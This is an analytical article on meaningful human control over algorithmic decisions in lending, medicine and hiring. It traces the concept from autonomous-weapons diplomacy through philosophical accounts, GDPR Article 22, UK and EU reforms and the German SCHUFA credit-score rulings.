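# Meaningful human control over algorithmic decisions on medical care, credit, education and employment

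## What meaningful human control means and how it moved beyond weapons

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people who delegate a decision to a machine keep enough understanding, authority and responsibility that the decision still counts as theirs. Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced the phrase in 2013. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have since applied the idea to consequential decisions in civilian life, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan, denying treatment, setting a grade or ending a job.

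Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan. Software turns her income, debts and payment history into a score, which falls below the bank's cut-off, and a loan officer sees a recommendation to refuse. The officer clicks to confirm, and the bank sends a letter with the officer's name on it. The officer took the last step, but may not know what went into the score or have time to find out. It is unclear whether the refusal is the officer's decision in any sense that would matter to the applicant, or what would make it so. The officer might need more information or real power to approve the loan, or perhaps someone more senior would need to understand the software and answer for what it does.

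If no human involvement could have changed the result, the refusal is a solely automated decision, the category covered by Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. If the software gives a score, ranking or recommendation to a person who formally decides, it is decision support. The bank's arrangement looks like decision support, but whether it is depends on what the officer actually does. Human review means that a person examines an automated result, either before it takes effect or after the applicant objects. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the output. Token review is review that exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the result. One common cause is automation bias, the tendency (which psychologists have studied in experiments) to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Contestability is the applicant's practical ability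 to challenge the refusal and get it changed, which a bank may fail to provide even if its officers are careful, or provide even if they are not.

### The phrase and the weapons talks

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a dispute over British defence policy. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step", and as legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons law, contrasted the two statements. The NGO pointed out that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, and that this alone cannot be sufficient control. The paper called for meaningful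 human control over individual attacks and listed minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system proposes a particular object as a target, and the likely effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

These requirements translate to the loan easily enough, at least on the surface. The officer should know why the software proposes a refusal and what a refusal will do to the applicant, should take the decision by a deliberate act, and should answer for it. (Whether an argument about killing carries the same force when the stake is a loan is a matter of dispute.)

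The words "individual attacks" matter as much as the word "meaningful". Article 36 (2016) later warned that as weapons became more autonomous, militaries might stretch the idea of an attack until one legal judgement covered many strikes over a wide area and a long time. Similarly, in lending, a credit committee that approves a cut-off once a year makes a human decision about a policy, and thousands of refusals can follow without anyone judging an individual applicant.

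States took to the phrase quickly. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, give several reasons. Unlike a call for a ban, the phrase left room for some autonomous functions in weapons. Diplomats without technical training could understand it, and it let them avoid the old argument about where automation ends and autonomy begins. In May 2014, states held an expert meeting in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Many delegations there welcomed the phrase as a basis for discussion, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

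The phrase's openness made it attractive but also hard to define. UNIDIR described rival readings of nearly every word. Some took control to mean that an operator monitors the system and makes all the critical decisions, especially the decision to attack. Others thought designers could exercise enough control in advance by building a reliable, predictable system, without anyone approving each strike. When the phrase omitted "over individual attacks", people could also disagree about whether the control applied to the weapon, its critical functions or each use. American policy referred to "appropriate levels of human judgment", while British policy referred to "human control". A strict definition would have caused problems too. UNIDIR cited the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the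 2014 meeting.

Article 36 thought the complaint about vagueness missed the point, because "meaningful" was meant to mark a threshold that states still had to negotiate. Until they did, "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would have been just as vague. That reply is fair, but it means that anyone who borrows the phrase for another field has to define what "meaningful" requires there.

The states have still not agreed on a definition for weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, found that the phrase had no universally accepted definition and no place in existing humanitarian law. In November 2026 the convention's review conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Around 100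 countries had wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, and the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

### In, on and out of the loop

An older vocabulary classifies systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts, as the bank's software waits for the loan officer. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, the software sends out refusals while a supervisor monitors them and can halt or reverse them. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. The applicant gets her refusal seconds after she applies, without anyone at the bank having seen it.

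These labels describe a person's position, which may give them little control. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for delegates in Geneva, gives the example of an operator who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That operator is in the loop, and so is a loan officer who confirms every recommendation as it appears.

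The same memo gives a contrasting example, a sensor-fused weapon that searches a target area for, say, the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strikes the first object that matches. The commander cannot intervene after launch, but chose the area, knows its size, and knows that the weapon will operate only briefly. Article 36 counted those limits as important determinants of human control. So a person may exercise some control before the machine acts and very little when it does.

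### Tracking and tracing

The most influential attempt to say what meaningful human control consists of is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. The paper starts from a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees a reason to help someone in danger on the street, but cannot make himself go out, does not meet the first condition. A brainwashed person does not meet the second, because the reasons he responds to are somebody else's.

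Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people decide, and apply the same two conditions to people and machine together. They call the resulting conditions tracking and tracing, and hold that both are necessary for meaningful human control. They add that their ideas apply equally to automated decisions based on machine learning, which can include decisions about loans.

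Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Under a counterfactual test adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, the system must get the right answer and would also have to get it right if the facts were different. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

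Suppose that the bank's legitimate reason for refusing the applicant is that she could not keep up the repayments. Tracking then requires both of the following:

- If she could not keep up the repayments, the system would recommend refusal.
- If she could keep them up, the system would not recommend refusal.

Suppose that the model relies heavily on her postcode because many past borrowers there defaulted. The recommendation may be correct for her and for most of her neighbours. But the system would still refuse her if she had a much safer income and the same address, so it fails the second of these tests. Her postcode plays the same role as the snow in the picture. No credit model will pass both tests for every applicant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept probabilistic systems and suggest that in practice people may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability, but they do not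 say what it should be. Whoever applies the idea must decide how many creditworthy people a bank may turn away before its system stops tracking.

The definition also leaves open whose reasons count. It requires that the reasons be human and relevant, and the relevant people may include designers and legislators as well as the person using the system. In lending, a bank wants profit, a legislature may want lenders to ignore certain characteristics, and the applicant wants the bank to consider her circumstances. A system could follow the bank's reasons closely and neglect the others. The definition also has an uncomfortable implication. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war, in order to gain an advantage, has meaningful control over the attack and is culpable partly for that reason. By the same logic, a bank that deliberately builds unfair refusals into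 its software has meaningful control over them. Such control ensures that someone can answer for a decision, but the decision may still be a bad one.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately react to them because of those effects, for instance by blaming them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the bank, the modellers who built the score may know that it is unreliable for people with short credit histories but consider the refusals the lender's responsibility. The loan officer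 knows that complaints will come to her but believes the score is almost never wrong. Neither the modellers nor the loan officer meet both requirements, and the result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

Tracing can also lead back to earlier choices. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice at the moment of the crash and still be responsible for it because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue similarly that a pilot should check in advance whether the aircraft's systems will allow him to do what he ought to do, and that designers should not make such checks unduly difficult. In the loan example, this shifts attention to the manager's earlier choice of scoring software and to how much of it the maker let her inspect.

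Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. The two philosophers therefore disagree with Article 36, which wanted a positive human action for every attack, and with scholars such as Peter Asaro, who hold that an operator must make a decision close in time to each attack. On the Delft account, a fully automatic loan refusal could be under meaningful human control if the model responds to the right reasons and a manager understands it and answers for it. A refusal signed by an officer might not meet these conditions, even though a human took part.

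### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing give an engineer little idea of what to build. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, a Delft group that includes van den Hoven, proposed four properties that are more practical. One of their two running examples is an imagined hiring system in which applicants record answers on video and software scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The developers trained the software on interviews with current employees and on those employees' annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the applicants receive an explanation of the scores.

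The group first wants an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car engineers already specify the conditions, such as types of road, in which an automated car may drive itself. The group would add what the system morally ought and ought not to do. In hiring, this might include reducing discrimination and respecting applicants' control over how they present themselves. A bank would have to write down which applicants and products it may use the score for and which considerations must play no part, then keep the software within those limits.

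They also ask that people and software have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. In hiring, the first mismatch is over what "competence" means. A manager may read a high mark for teamwork as evidence that the applicant cooperates well, when the mark shows only that she talks like the people who already work there.

Then people need the ability and the authority to act on their responsibility. Borrowing from Flemisch and colleagues, the group states this as an ordering:

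ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over more than they are able to handle, or bear responsibility for more than they have authority over. The paper gives the example of a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations. Final authority without the ability to exercise it, the paper argues, does not put the manager in a position to act responsibly. Similarly, the bank has given the loan officer formal authority and full responsibility, but neither the time nor the reasons she needs to exercise that authority. Of the four properties, this one most directly explains what is wrong with token review.

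The last property is a set of explicit links between what the software does and the choices of people who know that they are responsible. Whoever sets the pass mark should know at that moment that they are responsible for its consequences. The links should also work backward, so that an investigator who starts from any outcome can find the human choices that led to it. The group concedes that this may be more demanding than tracing as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defined it, because it requires logging and reporting every relevant decision. The backward link matters a good deal for contestability, because without it an applicant can complain but nobody can find what needs correcting.

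Researchers from several disciplines developed the four properties through structured brainstorming. They illustrated the properties with hypothetical cases but did not test them on a working system. They believe that a system completely lacking any one property is not under meaningful human control, and that a system with all four still might not be. Each property is a matter of degree, and they say that how much is enough depends on the context. The list is therefore more useful for finding faults in a system than for certifying that it is under meaningful human control.

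### From cars to clinics and public offices

Driving was the first civilian test case. In their 2018 paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discussed automated cars and pointed out that changing the surroundings can improve control. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under control in a separate lane. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2020), Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worked on turning tracking into more specific design requirements for cars that switch between human and automated driving, using Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

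Discussion of meaningful human control soon extended to medicine. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues could already cite a 2019 article on surgical robots and a 2020 primer by Braun and colleagues on the ethics of AI decision support in the clinic, along with Wagner's 2019 work on content moderation in social media. Veluwenkamp wrote in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) that the term came from the weapons debate and that people now used it in many other contexts to specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps. In their introduction to a 2024 research handbook on the subject, Abbink and colleagues name recruitment systems that steer human decisions in harmful ways and medical tools that amplify existing biases in diagnosis or treatment. They also caution against overrating human control, since a machine may be faster and more accurate than a person and free of some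 human weaknesses, such as driving drunk.

The phrase "meaningful human control" is less common in public administration. The handbook has sections on mobility, recommender and decision-support systems, care, and the military, but none on government offices. Abbink and colleagues point to policy documents that address some of the same questions without using the term, including a 2018 document from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice and a 2019 document from the OECD. Official texts tend to refer to human oversight, intervention or review.

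Liu and Xu, writing in December 2025, call meaningful human control more a philosophy of control than a specific theory one could act on. They nonetheless propose matching the degree of human control to the risk of the task. Software may decide alone in routine, low-risk tasks such as data entry, and may propose decisions under human supervision in tasks of moderate risk. In high-risk tasks it should only support a person who decides. Their high-risk examples are surgical robots and autonomous weapons, but decisions about loans or dismissals would presumably belong there too, since they want people to keep the power to reject or alter outputs wherever social justice is at stake. They add that if a physician disputes the software's diagnosis, the system must let her change it, and the changed result must take effect. The same condition could apply to loan officers.

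## The European rule against decisions taken by machine alone

European data protection law restricted decisions by machine 35 years before campaigners began to speak of meaningful human control. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) begins the history of the rule with France's data protection law of 6 January 1978, which dealt with decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision on an automated profile of the person. Public bodies and private firms could use a profile, but not as the only basis. The law also gave people a right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

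In 1995 the EU extended the idea to all its member states. Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, which each state had to write into its own law, gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that rested solely on automated processing and evaluated things like their work performance, creditworthiness or conduct. In 1992, while the directive was still a draft, the European Commission had warned that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. That warning was about automation bias in people who still formally decide. The rule, however, covered only decisions in which nobody took part, and the current law has the same mismatch.

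The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies directly in every member state, replaced the directive on 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 kept the rule and added an explicit reference to profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

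The regulation does not define "decision". In the example of the bank, the refusal is obviously one, but the software reaches it in steps. It builds a profile from the applicant's data, calculates a score from the profile, and applies a threshold to the score to get an outcome. If one company calculates the score and another applies the threshold, it is less obvious which of them decides. The Court of Justice of the EU held in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

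A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the examples of an automatic refusal of an online credit application and of online recruitment without any human intervention. National data protection authorities, then working together as the Article 29 Working Party, adopted more detailed guidelines in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. Their criteria were how strongly a decision affects the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Their examples included decisions about access to credit, health services, jobs and university places. They thought most targeted advertising would fall outside the rule.

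The word "solely" has caused the most trouble. Read literally, it would exclude the refusal from Article 22 if the loan officer made a single click, because a person took part.

### What the guidelines ask of a reviewer

The Working Party rejected the literal reading of "solely" in Article 22. Its guidelines state that a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

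Oversight counts as human involvement only if the person doing it has the authority and competence to change the decision, and that person should consider all the relevant data. The loan officer has authority if she can approve the loan against the software's recommendation, and presumably has competence if she understands the score well enough to see when it might be wrong. She also needs the applicant's file so that she can check the recommendation against it. These requirements resemble the ordering of ability, authority and responsibility that the Delft group later proposed for designers.

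The guidelines do not specify how much time a reviewer needs or how often she should disagree. An officer might have the power, the training and the file, and still confirm every recommendation because she has ninety seconds for each. Her record of overrides would not settle whether her review is meaningful. If she never departs from the score, she may be rubber-stamping, or the software may be right about nearly everyone whose case she reviews. An investigator would have to look at how she handled individual files, particularly those where the score was wrong. The Working Party asked controllers to record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it takes place, in their data protection impact assessments (the written risk analyses that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing). The investigator could start with this record, although the bank itself writes it.

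The European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Working Party, endorsed these guidelines on the day the GDPR began to apply. The guidelines are not legislation, but the Board's members are the authorities that enforce the regulation.

### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision in any of three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
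- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Since a loan is a contract, the bank will most likely rely on the contract exception, which applies only if the automated decision is "necessary". The Working Party read the word narrowly. Automation is not necessary if the controller could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. But the guidelines accept that a large volume of applications can make automation necessary. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may have no practical way of drawing up a shortlist without software. A bank that receives forty loan applications a week could hardly justify automation on that ground.

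A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her view and challenge the decision. If our bank removed its loan officer, the applicant could still demand that somebody look at her case. Article 22 therefore provides for human control at two points. It does not apply if a person is meaningfully involved before the decision is made. Where it does apply and the controller relies on contract or consent, automation is lawful only if a person is available to intervene afterwards. Where a statute authorises the automation, that statute sets the safeguards.

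The rule is stricter for the GDPR's special categories of data, such as data on health or ethnicity. A solely automated decision may use them only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law, and the controller must add suitable safeguards. This matters most in medicine, where almost all useful data is about health. A contract with a patient would not by itself allow an insurer to use diagnoses in a solely automated refusal.

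These rights are of little use to someone who does not know that software refused her. Other articles of the GDPR therefore require controllers to disclose that they use automated decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that controllers must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must submit that claim to the authority or court and may not simply refuse to answer. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. These disclosure duties are arguably as important for contesting a decision as Article 22 itself, since an applicant who learns which debt counted against her can point out that she has paid it off.

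### A prohibition, or a right to invoke?

Under Article 22, a person has "the right not to be subject to" such decisions. Lawyers have disagreed about whether the applicant has to invoke this right or whether it is a prohibition worded as a right. On the first reading, a bank may refuse loans automatically until somebody objects. On the second, each automatic refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies, whether or not anyone complains.

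The article's wording favours the first reading, and so does its position in the chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object. The first reading also has a practical advantage. An instant credit approval has legal effects too, so under a prohibition a bank would need an exception to approve credit automatically, even though few customers would object.

The Working Party nevertheless read Article 22 as a prohibition, and I think its reading fits the rest of the article better. If automated decisions were lawful until someone objected, a bank would not need explicit consent, and the consent exception would be pointless. A right that people must invoke also gives the least protection to those who need it most, such as an applicant who will never object because she does not know that a machine refused her.

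The Court of Justice took the same view in the SCHUFA ruling, describing Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

### The gap that "solely" leaves

Even with token review ruled out, the word "solely" excludes many decisions that depend mostly on software. If the loan officer actually reads the files and overrides the software in one case out of fifty, her involvement is meaningful and Article 22 no longer applies. The score may almost entirely determine the result for the other 49 applicants, but the article gives them no right to have a person review the decision or to contest it. They keep their general rights under the GDPR, such as access to their data and correction of errors.

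A bank that fully automates its decisions must justify doing so under one of the exceptions and, if it relies on contract or consent, offer human intervention on request. This gives a bank an incentive to keep a hurried officer in the process, because it can then claim that neither requirement applies. If the claim succeeds, its customers may be worse off than those of a fully automated bank, who can at least ask for a person to reconsider. Outsiders cannot easily test the claim, because the bank holds the evidence about how its officers work.

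The gap is also why Article 22 is only a partial version of meaningful human control. Tracking and tracing are conditions on people and machine together, whereas Article 22 depends on whether a person took a real part in the individual decision. It does not address a poor scoring model whose recommendations a competent officer carefully considers and usually accepts.

### The United Kingdom reverses the default

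The UK kept its own copy of the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of this UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A British lender may now make significant decisions by machine alone without fitting them into one of the three exceptions, but it must tell applicants about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old approach survives mainly for decisions that use special category data, which still may not be made by machine alone unless narrow conditions apply.

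The Act also put into statute a test that the Working Party had set out only in guidelines. Under Article 22A, a decision rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. So the UK relaxed the rule on when a bank may automate decisions, but made it harder to argue that an officer's click counts as a human decision. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulations which cases do or do not involve a person meaningfully, so ministers could tighten or weaken the test.

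For now the details depend on the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, which published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq, the draft treats meaningful involvement as active review before a decision takes effect, not a token sign-off. A bank therefore could not cite its appeals team as proof that people make its lending decisions, because the team sees a case only after the refusal. The briefing adds that a company remains responsible for its decisions when it buys the software from someone else, which matters for the manager in our example who chose the scoring system.

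The ICO published the draft alongside a review of recruitment, which found that many employers were probably taking solely automated decisions without realising it. The ICO planned to issue final guidance in the summer of 2026. A statutory code of practice should follow in 2027 and will carry more weight, because courts will have to take it into account where relevant.

On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents, closing on 20 November. These systems carry out tasks in several steps and use other software along the way, often with little supervision. The ICO also set out its current expectations, which Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises. An organisation should assess the whole workflow, because a series of small machine decisions can together have a significant effect on someone, and human input at one point in the chain will not necessarily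 be meaningful. The reviewer should have authority to change the outcome and enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should also weigh the factors on which the system relied.

A lender might use one AI agent to gather a loan applicant's bank statements, another to flag unusual payments and a third to work out what she can afford, with an officer approving the final letter. If the second agent wrongly flags a one-off family gift as undeclared income, the officer can catch the error only by seeing that step. The ICO therefore recommends logs that let an organisation reconstruct what happened, and human involvement at "critical moments". It has not yet said how to identify those moments, which will be difficult in practice.

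### The Commission's proposal for the EU

The European Commission proposed its own changes on 19 November 2025, in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace the right at the opening of Article 22 not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of when such decisions are permitted. It would also let a controller rely on the contract exception even if it could have reached the decision by other means, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* explains. The bank with forty applications a week would no longer face the objection that its officers could easily read them.

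The Commission presents the package as simplification. Its broader programme aims to cut companies' paperwork and similar burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for smaller firms, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note to member states' ambassadors, records the Commission's assurance that it does not intend to weaken protections. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *The Data Omnibus*, calls the Article 22 amendment a "minor flexing" of the rules.

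There is a reasonable argument for the change. A person could, in principle, make almost any loan decision that software makes. If "necessary" meant that no human could do the job, the contract exception would cover almost nothing, which lawmakers presumably did not intend. The amendment would spare companies from having to argue that they receive enough applications to make automation necessary. Customers who want an answer in seconds would get one, and could still ask for human intervention if they disliked it.

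EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, argues that the Commission's proposal turns a ban with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that the new necessity test greatly expands companies' discretion. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also objects that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban.

The complaint about permission and prohibition seems to me the weaker of the two, at least if the list of permissible situations stays closed, because a decision outside it would remain unlawful. The complaint about the necessity test is stronger. Loans, insurance policies and jobs all involve contracts, so a looser contract exception would cover most of the private decisions that Article 22 was meant to restrain, which is more than "minor flexing". The applicant would be left with review after the fact,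 and its value depends on whether she asks for it and whether the reviewer is willing to change the result.

### The Council's position

Member states were sceptical early on. In February 2026 the Cypriot presidency of the Council drew up a first compromise text that deleted the Commission's change and would have kept the ban on fully automated decisions, according to the German news site Netzpolitik in *Datenschutz-Reform*. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the deletion. Truth on the Market's pro-reform article *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council was handing interpretive power back to the regulators whose "maximalist readings" had made reform necessary. The complaint concerned the whole package, but it can also be applied to Article 22, because without the amendment the Working Party's narrow reading of "necessary" stands.

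The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in document ST 14756/2026. Summaries by the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Digital Rulebook* (2026), and by The Brussels Times, in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, describe its changes to the GDPR on matters such as pseudonymised data, excessive requests and scientific research, but mention none to Article 22. That suggests that the February deletion survived, though a summary can omit a small amendment and only the document itself can confirm this. The loudest criticism of the October text, from the privacy organisation noyb in *AI* (2026), is of a different provision, which would make it much easier for companies to use personal data for AI.

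Article 22 remains in force unchanged during the negotiations. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to adopt one in February 2027. The Commission's version of the contract exception could return in the talks with the Council.

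## Credit: the SCHUFA score and the question of who decides

A German lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA, a private company, sells banks, landlords and phone companies a score that estimates how likely a person is to pay. It calculates the score by grouping the person with others who have similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they have.

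OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether calculating a score can in itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

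The Wiesbaden judges feared that if only the lender counted as making the decision, OQ could not get an explanation of the refusal. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind her score. The lender might have to, but could not, because it had bought the score and did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

### Why a score can be a decision

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), delivered on 7 December, interprets "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The "solely" requirement was then met because software alone produces the score. To decide whether the score has a serious enough effect, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. A score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant, even though the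 bank refuses the loan. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

This is why Article 22 can apply to the agency even when a loan officer takes part in the bank's decision. The score was complete before she opened the file, and no person took part in producing it. Her conduct still matters indirectly. If she and her colleagues weigh the score against other evidence and regularly lend to people with low scores, the bank is not drawing strongly on it, and Article 22 does not apply to the agency. If they refuse nearly everyone below the cut-off, Article 22 does apply, even if an employee signs each refusal.

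The CJEU also had the practical concern that if the score were only a preparatory step, companies could get around Article 22 by having one calculate the score and another formally make the decision. The judges thought this would leave a gap in legal protection, for much the same reason as the court in Wiesbaden.

The ruling did not outlaw credit scores, but it meant SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions in Article 22. The only German law that might have provided one was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which regulated the use of scores but not their production. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that section 31 qualified, and the CJEU left them to decide. If it did not qualify, SCHUFA had been violating Article 22.

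### How strong is "strongly"?

The judgment gives no figure for how much a lender must rely on the score. It refers to a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, a score that plays "a determining role", and refusals in "almost all cases", which are slightly different tests. As a comment on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the CJEU took the facts about lenders from the Wiesbaden court's description, so another court with different evidence could reach a different result.

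Even a high refusal rate would not by itself show how much the score influenced a bank's decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 96 of 100 applicants whose scores are below its cut-off, but 90 of those 96 had incomes too low for the loan anyway. The score changed the outcome for six people. To measure the score's influence, an investigator would have to compare applicants with similar incomes and different scores, and only the bank has the data for that.

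MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* observes that the effect of a score depends mainly on how lenders behave. Under the test, SCHUFA could therefore send the same score to two banks and be making an automated decision about the applicant at only one of them, without knowing which.

German courts disagreed about what an applicant has to prove. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court judgment, is the most generous. It presumes that a company which pays for scores relies on them, unless the agency shows otherwise. Two months later, a higher court's judgment, OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), held that a mere possibility of influence is not enough. OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) went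 further and excluded cases in which a third party steps in and takes responsibility for the decision. That is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's judgment, since a lender always formally makes the decision.

Four people asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it had calculated their scores, and the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered it to disclose, among other things, how it weighted the main criteria. On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, set these judgments aside because the Dresden judges had not checked whether any company had based a decision on the scores. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), claimants must in principle prove that a company did so, but the BGH made this much easier. They need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision, such as the refusal of a loan, came at around the same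 time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive.

This seems a sensible way to divide the burden. An applicant cannot see how the bank uses the score, but SCHUFA has a contract with the bank and can ask. To rebut the presumption, SCHUFA would presumably need the bank's records of what its loan officers considered and how often they departed from the score. A bank that claims its officers exercise judgement would have to produce evidence.

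SCHUFA welcomed the rulings, although the BGH found its 2023 answers inadequate. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) reports that SCHUFA had sent the claimants tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities of payment, and referred them to the internet for the rest. If the Dresden court now finds that the scores were decisive, SCHUFA will have to explain more.

The Berlin lawyer Beata Hubrig argues in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) that the BGH has reduced a right to control one's own data to a tool for limiting damage, because people may look into the calculation only after it has harmed them. The BGH's position does follow from the CJEU's reasoning, since if no lender acts on a score, the agency has made no decision to explain. But the problem Hubrig describes is real. Under this ruling, someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year can't find out what is lowering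 her score until she has been turned down.

### Two reviewers, each with half of the case

Article 22 gives people a right to human intervention by the controller, and the CJEU requires at least the same protection where a national law authorises the decision. If the score is the decision, SCHUFA is the controller and must provide the human reviewer.

SCHUFA's reviewer can check whether a debt belongs to the right person, whether it has been paid, and whether the software calculated the score correctly. She does not normally know how much the applicant wants to borrow, what he earns in his new job, or whether his parents will guarantee the loan, and she cannot grant the loan herself. Suppose she discovers that SCHUFA still lists a debt the applicant settled last year. She corrects the entry and the score rises, but the bank has already refused the loan, and the SCHUFA judgment does not require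 it to reconsider.

The loan officer has the opposite problem. She knows the loan and can approve it, but the CJEU accepted that a lender generally does not have the information behind the score. If she suspects the score is wrong, she cannot find out why.

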